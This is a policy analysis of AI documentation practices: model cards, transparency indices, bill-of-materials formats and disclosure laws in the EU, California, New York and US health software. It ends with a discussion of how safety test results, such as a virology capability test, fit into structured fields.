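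The cards covered engineering more often than safety. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needed. About 65% addressed safety evaluation, often superficially, and about 20% addressed interpretability, which is how well people can explain what happens inside the model.

Mamirov and colleagues then scored the public documentation of 50 models, each out of 100 points, giving more weight to safety. The documentation lost the most points on tests for deception (148 of a possible 200 across all the models, or 74%), hallucinations (124, or 62%) and child safety (116, or 58%).

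These percentages are easier to interpret than the ranking, which depends on the weights. The results of red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, are worth only 1 point per model, so they could account for at most 50 lost points across the 50 models. The models also include vision systems. A program that recognises traffic signs doesn't need a test for deception, but its developer loses the points anyway because there is no way to mark an item as not applicable.

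### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assesses companies on everything they disclose about their main model, whether or not the information is in a model card. It uses 100 yes-or-no indicators, from the size of the training data to the protection of whistleblowers. The 13 companies assessed scored an average of 40.69. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

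The average score was 58 in 2024, but the fall since then overstates the decline in disclosure, because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same and some of the others became stricter. An earlier edition gave a point for any clear description of what a model could do, even one as vague as "text generation". Companies now have to list the abilities they specifically trained for. Some disclosure did decline, however. AI21 Labs published its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not for its 2025 model.

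As in the model cards, safety information was scarcer than information that helps sell the product. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, while four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Nine listed the risks they had considered, but only three published evidence on how well their safeguards worked. None disclosed how much the training data overlapped with the test questions, and a model that has already seen the answers will look more capable than it is.

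The two scoring systems can disagree sharply. xAI scored about 80% in the Atlas, among the best results, but tied for last in the index. The Atlas gives 45 of its 100 points to safety tests and critical risks, while the index has many indicators on data, computing power and the company itself. They also covered different documents. The index assessed Grok 3, while the documents that Mamirov and colleagues reviewed included a later card for Grok 4.1, which concentrates on refusals, attacks and dangerous uses. A single transparency score is therefore of little use unless the reader knows which questions went into it.

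### What the machine-readable formats can express

Researchers who find that documents vary too much tend to propose a new template. Mehraj and colleagues propose one, and Yang and colleagues propose another with 217 entries, which a single person derived from 240 projects. Mamirov and colleagues warn against adding a new framework to the many that already exist, but they recommend a shared core of 20 to 30 fields built on top of the existing ones. The formats designed for software are harder to compare than these templates because they describe different things.

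AI Cards, the specification by Golpayegani and colleagues, describes one use of an AI system. Its worked example is Proctify, an imaginary tool that watches students through their webcams during online exams. The card lists the tool's purpose, the people subject to it and whether they can challenge its output. For each of four areas, including health and fundamental rights, it gives the likelihood and severity of harm and the risk that remains after safeguards. The machine-readable version can also record that the tool raises more false alarms for students who wear glasses. It links each risk to its causes, consequences and safeguards, so an auditor could search for systems that might discriminate and have no safeguard against it.

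There is little evidence that people would find AI Cards useful. Golpayegani and colleagues surveyed 23 students, some of whom already held senior jobs, and got an average usability score of 66.3 out of 100, close to the scale's usual average of 68. The students tended to think users would need help from a technical person.

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. A company can use it to check, for instance, whether its products contain a library with a newly discovered flaw. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover AI models too. They record where a model came from well, including its supplier, licence and datasets, but can record less about its risks. SPDX has a field for a safety risk assessment, with four possible values: low, medium, high or serious. CycloneDX lets the developer name an ethical risk and describe how to reduce it. It can also hold separate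 test results for different groups of people, with confidence intervals.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined such lists for about 98,000 Hugging Face models. A licence appeared in 73%, datasets in 39%, technical limitations in 17%, a safety risk assessment in 10% and intended use in none. The absence of intended use is unlikely to reflect what developers wrote, since Mehraj and colleagues found it in 69 of their 90 cards. The likely cause is the software that produced the lists. Hugging Face's header has no entry for intended use, so the software may have had no source for it. A reader who judged developers by these lists could wrongly blame them for information lost in the conversion.

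Three other formats cover narrower ground:

- **Croissant** describes datasets. It tells software which files a dataset contains and what each column means, and an extension adds how people collected the data and which biases they know of. A model card can link to it, but it contains nothing about how the finished model behaves.
- **Evaluation Cards** bring together published test results for language models and score how fully developers reported them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) warns that a high score reflects good paperwork and not a rigorous test, and that developers may present the one as the other.
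- **Hazard identifiers**, which Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose, would give every known safety flaw a number, as security researchers already do for software vulnerabilities. A system card could then list the flaws that the developer has fixed since release.

Suppose a developer releases Larch, a language model that answers customers' questions for online shops. The table shows part of its record, with simplified SPDX field names, and four other facts the developer knows.

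| What the developer knows | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| The model's name and version | Name, version | Larch, 1.2 |
| It answers shoppers' questions | Domain | Customer service |
| It gets 91% of test questions right | Metric | Accuracy: 0.91 |
| It sometimes invents refund terms | Limitation | "May state refund terms incorrectly." |
| The developer considers it fairly safe | Safety risk assessment | Low |
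| Testers got it to reveal another customer's address in 37 of 1,000 attempts | No slot | |
| The testers were the developer's own staff and had two days | No slot | |
| A filter stops most such attempts, but only in the developer's own app | No slot | |
| Nobody has tested it in any language except English | No slot | |

The developer could mention all four facts in the free text under "Limitation", or invent a metric called "address leaks". But no field in the record prompts it to, and another developer would choose a different name or leave the result out. In CycloneDX, the developer could record the leak as a named risk and the filter as its remedy, though both would be in prose. In the current record, a shop that downloads Larch sees "Low" and cannot tell that the rating depends on two days of tests and a filter the shop doesn't have.

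### Whether language models make fields unnecessary

If software can recognise 97 different headings as sections on usage, there may be little point in making developers agree on one. For the Atlas, for example, Mamirov and colleagues scored 50 models without any cooperation from developers. For each item on their list, such as resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), their program writes search queries and collects passages from model cards, reports and blog posts. Three language models then independently label the information as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the majority label is used.

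This produces a judgement about the documentation, not a comparable value. From the label "detailed", a buyer can learn that the developer wrote something substantial about jailbreaks, but not how often they succeeded. The program's error rate is also unknown. Mamirov and colleagues showed that it works on documents for several types of model, but they did not compare its labels with those of human readers. A vote among three models can correct an error by one of them, but if the search misses a passage, all three will report that the information is absent.

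Wan and colleagues compared their own searches with those of an AI agent built on Claude 4, a 2025 model. Both looked for information about six companies that had not submitted any for the index. Out of 100 indicators per company, the researchers found more than the agent on 8, on average, and the agent found more on 13. The agent was better at collecting facts scattered across many web pages, and worse on training data and computing power, where the answer was often deep inside a long document. It also returned passages that looked relevant but were not, which an expert had to remove. Human scoring was imperfect too, as two researchers who scored the companies independently disagreed on 138 of 1,300 scores.

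Current models are far more capable than Claude 4, so the agent's results are probably a low estimate of what software can do now. The objection is therefore largely right about collecting what developers have already published. A regulator who wants the licence terms of a thousand models no longer needs developers to list them under the same heading.

The history of the index suggests that asking developers specific questions helps get them to publish what they have left out. In 2023 the researchers looked for public information on 100 indicators, and the average company scored 37. In 2024 they kept the same indicators but asked each company to submit a report that addressed every one. The average score rose to 58, and companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The questions may not account for the whole rise, because the set of companies had changed and those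 willing to take part may have been more open to begin with. But every company assessed in both years disclosed something new.

A required field could also show why a result is missing. When the Atlas labels a child safety test "absent", the developer may not have run it, or may have run it without publishing the results. The field could offer the options "not tested" and "tested but not published".

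Companies report to the index voluntarily. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies that the researchers contacted submitted a report, and in 2025, 7 of 23 did. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer.

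## AI documentation that the law requires

By December 2026, several laws required AI developers to document their models, though not all had taken effect. Some prescribe a form, while others only list topics to cover.

| Law | What developers must document | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The model, its training data and, for the most capable models, its risks | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
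| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Basic facts about each system, in a database | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's frontier AI law | The developer's approach to catastrophic risk, and each new model | In force since January 2026 |
| California's AB 2013 | Training data | In force since January 2026, court challenge pending |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's frontier law | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
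| US health-software rule | A fixed list of facts about predictive models | In force, with a proposal to remove it |

### Four documents under the EU AI Act

A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can handle many kinds of task. Its provider must keep technical documentation on how it built the model. The EU's voluntary code of practice includes a form for this documentation. Providers enter dates, model size and types of input in fields or tick boxes, and describe design choices and the training process in prose.

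The form marks who is entitled to each item. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can get the number of parameters to two significant figures, but a company building a product on the model gets only a range. The public sees none of the form. Providers send it to the AI Office or national authorities only on request, so regulators may not see it for years. Providers that have not signed the code's transparency chapter have to document their models in some other way. xAI is one of them, although it signed the safety chapter (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*).

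The second document, the summary of training content, is public. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes its template as a "common minimal baseline". The template is a six-page Word file with sections on the model, the sources of its data and how the provider processed them. Providers tick boxes to show which kinds of data they used and which of three size ranges the data falls into, then describe the content in their own words. They must also summarise the most relevant websites they crawled. Large companies must list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content.

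Providers of the most capable models must also give the AI Office a safety report, normally by the time they release the model. Under the code of practice, the report covers the model's abilities, the risks the provider considered, the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. It is almost entirely prose. A separate document, the safety framework, describes the provider's general approach, including who is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that providers must allocate: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

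According to Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, the AI Office has been able to demand documentation, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures since 2 August 2026. But she argues that companies still partly define the key terms of the rules it enforces. A provider decides what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and doesn't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

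Suppose two developers test whether their models help people make a dangerous pathogen. One stops after two days and the other after two months, and neither has found a worrying result. Both can report that they found no serious risk, so an official comparing the reports needs to know how each developer decided it had tested enough.

The last of the four documents, the database entry, is for high-risk systems and is the closest to a set of fields. The Act requires the provider's name, the system's trade name and status, the countries where it is available, its intended purpose, and a concise description of its inputs and logic. The provider also uploads the instructions for use. The public part of the database must be machine-readable, but entries for systems used in policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section.

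Nobody approves an entry before it appears, although national authorities can investigate the system later. Entries also have no field for an error rate. Software could list every hiring tool on sale in Spain, but anyone ranking them by accuracy would have to look for the figures in each tool's instructions.

The database covers sensitive uses such as hiring and education, for which the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027. AI in products with their own safety laws, such as toys, doesn't go into this database and has until August 2028.

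### What the EU training summaries say

The training summaries are the only EU documents of these that outsiders have been able to study in any number. Blankvoort and colleagues broke the template down into 242 questions, such as whether a summary gives the provider's name and whether it gives the provider's contact details. They scored each answer as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, gave more weight to important questions, and left out questions that did not apply.

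In January 2026, five months after the duty began, they found only four summaries. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They also scored an unlabelled Microsoft document about its Phi-4 model. The document resembled the template and got 33% for transparency and 25% for usefulness. Microsoft had answered a question about using public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". That entry would pass a completeness check, though it doesn't answer the question.

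Many more summaries appeared around the start of enforcement on 2 August 2026. The summary for GPT-5.5 is dated 29 July. The one for GPT-5.2 is dated 30 July, although OpenAI had released that model the previous December. OpenAI finished the summary for GPT-6 Astra on 2 September, a day before the model went on the EU market. The template had already been available for a year, so the threat of fines seems to have done more than the template to get summaries published.

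The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which developed the scoring method, now tracks the summaries online. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gave average grades of C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. By early December, its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, plus 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. Some of those 46 may be variants that another model's summary covers. OpenAI, for instance, published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the researchers could not tell whether Sol needed its own.

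Of the 64 summaries graded for usefulness so far, 11 got a B+ or better and 27 got a D+ or worse. All six from OpenAI and all eight from Anthropic got a D+. The seven that got an A+ came from Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France and Bria AI, none of which is a leading lab.

These grades depend on more than how candid the providers were. The template has very few questions about licensed data, so Bria, which trained its model only on such data, had fewer chances to lose points. The researchers also counted optional entries as mandatory, so a summary can meet the legal requirements and still get a mediocre grade. But some of the gaps are in required entries. In August the researchers found that no provider had named the websites it crawled.

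OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) contains examples of both kinds of answer. In the entry for the most relevant domain names, OpenAI lists types of site, such as "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories", but names no sites. The owner of a recipe website can't tell from this whether OpenAI used the site. Another entry covers the commercially available models that generated synthetic data, meaning training material written by AI. OpenAI names its own models here, "including GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4". Both entries are free text in the same document, so the format alone can't explain the difference. A list of websites could give copyright holders evidence for a lawsuit, but the names of OpenAI's own older models probably couldn't.

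Even the tick boxes give only a rough idea of how much data a model was trained on. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), so the top of the range is 10,000 times the bottom. OpenAI ticked the only box above 10 trillion, and it would have ticked the same box for a model trained on ten times as much text. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises the template for accepting such ranges instead of precise figures.

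OpenAI also ticked "Other (see below)" on a yes-or-no question about whether it had signed commercial licensing agreements with rights holders. It explained that it enters into broad partnerships that may include access to content. This may well describe its contracts accurately, but a program that counts providers with licensing deals could not classify the answer as a yes or a no.

Vague dates cause a similar problem. For the latest date of data collection, OpenAI wrote that the training data included "some data collected no later than 6 August 2026". Read literally, this doesn't limit when the rest was collected. The Dublin researchers found the same kind of wording in Anthropic's summaries. They also noted that most providers say they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but don't specify the version. Common Crawl publishes new versions periodically, so a writer looking for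 her blog would need to know which one to search.

There is also no central place to find the summaries. The researchers found several only by following links through help pages. *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, an independent project, has turned archived summaries into a dataset with one row per field, allowing comparisons that a common database could have offered from the start. Blankvoort and colleagues concluded that a more structured template would have made their assessment far easier.

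The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The AI Office is also investigating the training summaries, according to the Dublin group's website. General-purpose model providers that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

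### AB 2013, California's training-data law

AB 2013 also requires developers to publish information about training data, but it has no template. Developers of generative AI offered to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their own websites. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) lists the 12 topics the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the dates of collection and first use, and any cleaning. Developers must also say whether they bought or licensed the data, whether the data contain copyrighted material or personal information, and whether they used synthetic data.

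Several of these topics would suit a yes-or-no field or a date, but the law lets developers answer in any form and does not define how detailed a high-level summary should be. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how objections about trade secrets and feasibility led the legislature to weaken its original requirement, replacing "a description" with "a high-level summary" and accepting general ranges for the number of data points.

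Shen and colleagues looked at what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had posted when the law took effect. Google used one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube to Gemini. It wrote that its datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". Anthropic's document was the most detailed and tried to address every topic. But Shen and colleagues thought none of the documents was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, or to change how companies use data.

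Critics have been harsher about Anthropic's filing. Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* describes it as apparently "written to be maximally vague". Both verdicts can be right, because Anthropic can answer more of the questions than its competitors while revealing little in each answer. For example, Goodwin notes that Anthropic disclosed that it uses a general-purpose web crawler, while OpenAI did not say how it collects public data, but neither company named a dataset.

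Smaller developers have filed too. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) has numbered headings that follow the law's list. Under the heading about the purpose of the datasets, the company writes that they further its "public benefit mission to create human-centered AI models", which would be true of any dataset it chose to use.

The table uses OpenAI's two disclosures to roughly compare an open-ended list of topics with a template. The left column comes from OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, and the right column comes from its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra.

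| Topic | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | "Trillions of tokens" of all kinds | Over 10 trillion tokens of text, over 1 billion images, over 1 million hours each of audio and video |
| Collection dates | Since about 2018 | Crawled data from about March 2013 to May 2026 |
| Synthetic data | Used | Used, with three models named |
| Public datasets | None named | Common Crawl |
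| Crawler | None named | GPTBot |
| Websites crawled | None named | None named |

The EU summary is clearly more informative. For instance, it names the crawler, which lets website owners block it. The template is part of the reason for the difference. But the EU document also covers a single model, while the California one covers everything OpenAI offers in the state, and the EU's penalties are much larger. The last row shows that a company determined to withhold an answer can do so even when there is a template.

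OpenAI said in its California disclosure that it started collecting data in about 2018, but the crawled data in its EU summary go back to 2013. Both can be true if OpenAI later obtained pages that someone else had crawled, though it doesn't say so in either document.

Shen and colleagues argue that even perfect compliance would not achieve what the law's supporters wanted. A novelist who suspects that a company trained on her book learns little from a statement that the data include copyrighted works. She needs to be able to submit the book and get a yes or no, which no current policy requires. Shen and colleagues use the term "specification gap" for the difference between a disclosure rule's purpose and the information it requires. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) similarly argues that the California and EU rules leave hidden the practices, standards and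 reasons that shape AI systems.

They describe two more gaps. The second is in enforcement, because AB 2013 puts no agency in charge of checking filings. The state would probably have to sue under its general law on unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A private plaintiff would have to show a financial loss caused by the missing disclosure, not by the training itself. Because an honest list of copyrighted sources could lead to much more expensive lawsuits, a company may be better off disclosing too little. The third gap is between disclosure and any change in behaviour. If every good model has been trained on most of the internet, a customer who objects to that has no good alternative.

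California's Justice Department has requested money to enforce the law, which suggests that the state intends to do so, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). xAI is trying to stop it, arguing that the law is unconstitutionally vague, compels speech and takes the company's trade secrets. *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that the company told the court the law would "eviscerate" trade secret protection. California replies that it is asking for ordinary facts that help consumers choose a product, and that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to publish.

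A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continues. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later, so the duty remains in force. Meanwhile, xAI has posted a summary that lists broad groups of data, much like OpenAI's.

The state's lawyers told the court that a high-level description is enough to comply with the law. That argument makes the law easier to uphold, but if the state wins, it may find the law harder to enforce against a company that files three vague paragraphs. At the hearing, one of the judges asked where the state's power to demand information would end.

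### Frontier models in California and New York

California's other AI disclosure law covers catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places stricter duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They also publish a transparency report with each new model. Part of the report could easily be a form: the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. The rest is prose summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of risks from using their models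 internally, but the public doesn't see these summaries.

The law prescribes the content of the transparency report but not its layout, and developers may include it in a longer document such as a system card, so a reader may have to search a 200-page PDF for a few facts. No agency reviews the report before publication. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including for a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. This gives developers a reason not to lie, but they can still choose a test their model is likely to pass.

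Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed an amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended act closely follows California's law in many respects. It now identifies large developers by revenue instead of computing power, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

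From 1 January 2027, developers in New York will have to file disclosures with the state, publish detailed documents on how they manage risk, and report safety incidents, according to Davis Polk. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* says the report on each model will include the model's release date, supported languages and output modalities. These are the same easily coded facts as in California.

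New York differs from California mainly in who will supervise the developers. It is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services with broad powers to make and enforce rules. If those powers cover the format of the documents, the office could turn the list of topics into a standard form without waiting for the legislature. The office has no filings to examine yet, so it is too early to say whether it will read them more closely than California does.

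### Predictive models in health software

A federal rule on health software has a narrower scope than the state laws but a longer list of required facts. It applies to patient-record software certified under a programme run by ONC, the federal health IT office. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software, according to National Law Review.

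Some of this software includes models that predict, for example, which patients are likely to return to hospital within a month. Since the end of 2024, a vendor that supplies such a model has had to give users a set of facts about it, 31 according to *ONC HTI-1*, a guide to the rule. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists many of these, including the developer, the source of funding, the output, the intended use, unsuitable uses, descriptions of the training and test data, and whether the model uses information such as a patient's demographic group.

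The rule sets the topics, and the vendor describes each one in plain language. Users must be able to reach these descriptions from within the software, directly or through a link. Suppose a rural hospital is considering a sepsis prediction model that was developed using data from city hospitals with mostly younger patients. The hospital can read this in the entry on training data and test the model on its own patients before relying on it. However, hospitals comparing models from different vendors still have to interpret each vendor's prose.

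A vendor may state that information is not available for certain facts, such as whether anyone has validated the model on outside data. Certification mainly establishes that the software can display the entries, not that their performance figures are right. The entries appear inside the product and vendors need not publish them, so outside researchers cannot easily collect them as the Dublin group collected the EU summaries.

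ONC now wants to drop the requirement. Its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposal would remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven others. One of those revisions would "fully remove" what ONC calls the AI model card requirements. The proposal's general aim is to reduce burden and costs for developers and providers. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* adds that ONC cites a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The rule was still a proposal in late August 2026, but if ONC adopts it, the change will apply from the day the final rule takes effect, according to ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*.

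The argument about clinical utility has some merit. A doctor with ten minutes for a patient is unlikely to open a description of a model's training data, just as workers seldom consult safety data sheets. Writing and updating 31 entries for every model costs vendors money they could spend on testing, and that money is wasted if nobody reads the entries.

A hospital's purchasing committee may also read the entries, and it has more time than a doctor at the bedside and can refuse to buy the tool. *ONC HTI-1* treats the entries as a required item when a hospital decides whether to adopt a clinical AI tool, and reports that several large academic medical centres have adopted the model card as a standard format for their own tools. The California Attorney General (2026), in a letter to ONC about the proposal, compares the requirement to a nutrition label. Shen and colleagues note that American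 regulators have done little to check nutrition labels, which is a reason to be careful with that comparison. In 1994, FDA found that 48% of randomly sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content.

ONC proposed removing the requirement only about a year after the entries became due. That left little time to show a benefit to patients, especially since researchers cannot easily access the entries. The lack of evidence is therefore a weak reason to conclude that the entries are useless, though it does not show that they help either. ONC could have settled the matter better by collecting a sample of entries and asking hospitals whether any had affected a purchasing decision.

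### What developers may withhold

Each of these laws lets developers keep some information from the public. The laws differ in whether readers can see that information has been left out and in who gets the full version.

| Document | What the public doesn't get | Who sees more |
|---|---|---|
| EU documentation form | The whole form | The AI Office and national authorities on request, and in part companies that build on the model |
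| EU training summary | Most details of licensed and private datasets | The AI Office, if it asks |
| EU safety report | The full report | The AI Office |
| California frontier documents | Passages the developer redacts | Nobody automatically |
| AB 2013 summary | Whatever the developer considers too detailed | Nobody automatically |
| Health-software entries | The entries themselves, unless the vendor publishes them | Users of the software |

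The EU template protects trade secrets by requiring less detail about the data most likely to be secret. For licensed datasets, a provider states only whether it has signed agreements and which of text, images, audio or video they cover. It must list other private datasets only if they are already publicly known. This avoids arguments over individual secrets, but a complete and truthful summary may contain almost no information about a large part of the data.

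Safety reports go to the AI Office without redactions. Under the code of practice, the provider publishes a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and may leave out details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a report that explains exactly how testers got a model to describe the production of a nerve agent would be useful to a regulator but also to someone who wanted to poison people.

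California lets frontier developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as they can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted information for five years. If a developer removes the success rate of an attack on its safeguards, readers should at least learn that it removed a test result and why. They can then ask the company about the result or treat its reassurances with more caution.

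AB 2013 has no procedure for withholding information as a trade secret. A developer that doesn't want to name a dataset can describe its data more generally, and readers can't tell how many sources it left out. When a fracking company marks an ingredient as a trade secret, the registry still shows an entry for that ingredient.

In California, the public can see that a developer has redacted a document, but the state does not routinely see the redacted text. The developer decides what to remove, writes the justification and keeps the only full copy. An official would probably have to open an investigation to compare the two versions, and would need some reason to suspect that the public version was misleading.

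## Which AI risk information fits into fields

California, New York and the EU tell AI developers which topics to cover but mostly let them answer in prose. An agency that wanted to turn those topics into a standard form would have to decide which ones fit into fields. The degreasing solvent's LD50 of 120 mg/kg fits a field very well, and the reasons it fits can serve as tests for other kinds of information.

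### Four tests for a field

- **Stable identity.** The entry describes something that stays the same, and readers can tell what it is. A CAS number identifies the solvent, and next year's batch will be the same substance.
- **Agreed measurement.** Competent people use the same method and get roughly the same result. For the LD50, they can follow an OECD guideline.
- **Meaning out of context.** The entry means the same after someone copies it into a spreadsheet beside other companies' entries. "LD50, oral, rat, 120 mg/kg" passes this test, and "fairly toxic" does not.
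- **Checking by a second party.** Someone other than the filer can find out whether the entry is true. Another laboratory can buy the solvent and repeat the study.

Even information about chemicals sometimes doesn't fit into standard fields. For example, some data sheets for carbon nanotubes gave the exposure limit for graphite. Risk information about AI models fits less often, though some of it does.

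| Information | Stable identity | Agreed measurement | Meaning out of context | Second party can check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and provenance | Yes, if the form separates weights from settings | Yes | Mostly | Often only with inside access | Fields |
| Test results | Yes, with the exact version | Partly | Only with the test conditions | Sometimes | Linked fields and a note |
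| Threshold classifications | Definitions change | No | No | Can dispute but not recalculate | A field linked to the definition and reasons |
| Safeguards | No | For some | No | Refusals, but rarely security | Dated fields for each product |
| Argument that the remaining risk is acceptable | Only for a given date | No | No | With access to the evidence | Prose, with fields that point to it |

### Identity and provenance

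A model's name isn't enough to identify what was tested, because one name can cover several versions and the same model can have several names. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights (the numbers that training produces) and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic also ran some tests on a "helpful-only" version with the safeguards removed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model with a setting that uses more computing power in parallel. OpenAI generally treats results for GPT-5.5 as good proxies for Pro, but tests Pro separately where the setting could change the risk. A form therefore needs separate fields for the weights, the settings and the safeguards.

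Developers can identify a model's weights exactly by publishing a hash, a short string that software computes from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. Sidhpurwala and colleagues recommend hashes for tracing training data, and they would work equally well for weights. Anyone who downloads an open model can recompute its hash, but only the developer or an inspector with access could do so for a closed model.

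Some facts about training data also fit into fields, such as whether the developer licensed a dataset or obtained people's consent, but they are hard to check. Shen and colleagues point out that nobody can learn from a finished model whether people consented, or whether the developer paid its data workers what it reported. A model can also memorise a text without ever reproducing it. Researchers have some methods for testing whether a developer really used the datasets it lists, but finding an unlisted dataset is very hard unless they already suspect which one it is. These fields are still worth having, because it is easier to prove in court that a "no" is false than that a vague paragraph is, but an inspector would need to see the contracts and the data to check the answers.

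### A biology test written as a record

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of multiple-choice questions about virology that include images. It comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety. Anthropic used an updated version to test Mythos 5.1, and the results would make a tidy record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| Snapshot tested | Final version, or earlier helpful-only version |
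| Test | VCT, updated version |
| Score | 0.58 |
| Average score of human experts | 0.221 |
| Score that Anthropic considers notable | 0.221 or more |
| Scores of earlier models | Mythos 5: 0.59; Opus 5: 0.55 |
| Relevant threat | Known biological weapons |
| Date of system card | 1 September 2026 |

One entry is unresolved because Anthropic's account is ambiguous. Anthropic writes on one page that it ran all the evaluations in that part of the card on the final snapshot, but two pages later it writes that several scores on the tests for known weapons came from the earlier helpful-only version. The VCT is one of those tests, but readers cannot tell whether its score is one of those from the earlier version. If the snapshot had been a required field, Anthropic would have had to specify which one produced the VCT score, and it might have noticed the ambiguity before publication.

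The version of the test matters just as much. On the old version, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56, so updating the test reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful. But if a database dropped the word "updated", it could rank Opus 5's old 0.59 above Mythos 5.1's new 0.58, although Mythos 5.1 scored higher when both took the same version. It could also show Mythos 5 improving from 0.56 to 0.59, although the model was the same.

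Refusals can distort scores far more. Suppose a model refuses half the questions and gets 60% of the others right. Its score is 30% if refusals count as wrong and 60% if they are excluded. SecureBio reports that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its biology tests, so it corrects their scores before comparing them with other models'. A field for the refusal rate would let readers make the correction themselves.

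More fields would not recover everything the record loses. Experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 did not find it better than an expert at helping to make a weapon, even though it scored more than twice the expert average. They reported that it got orders of magnitude wrong, guessed at doses and yields, and revised optimistic plans only when they challenged it. Users who knew enough to object caught these errors, but others carried them forward. The card also gives ratings from these exercises, on a scale from 0 (no useful information) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists rated the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. A median for the chemists would hide this disagreement, which may be the most informative part of the result.

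A record also makes a result from a test that its users distrust look as reliable as any other. Another of Anthropic's tests measures whether models can design DNA fragments that get past the screening systems of companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens. That result fits into a field, but the automatic grading may reject approaches that would work and pass designs that would not produce a working virus. Anthropic plans to drop the test for reasons like these. Someone who copied the entry without that explanation would compare models on the result without knowing about these problems.

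### The STREAM reporting standard

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting such tests and offer a three-page template. They consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. The table compares some of the information they ask for with Anthropic's account of the VCT.

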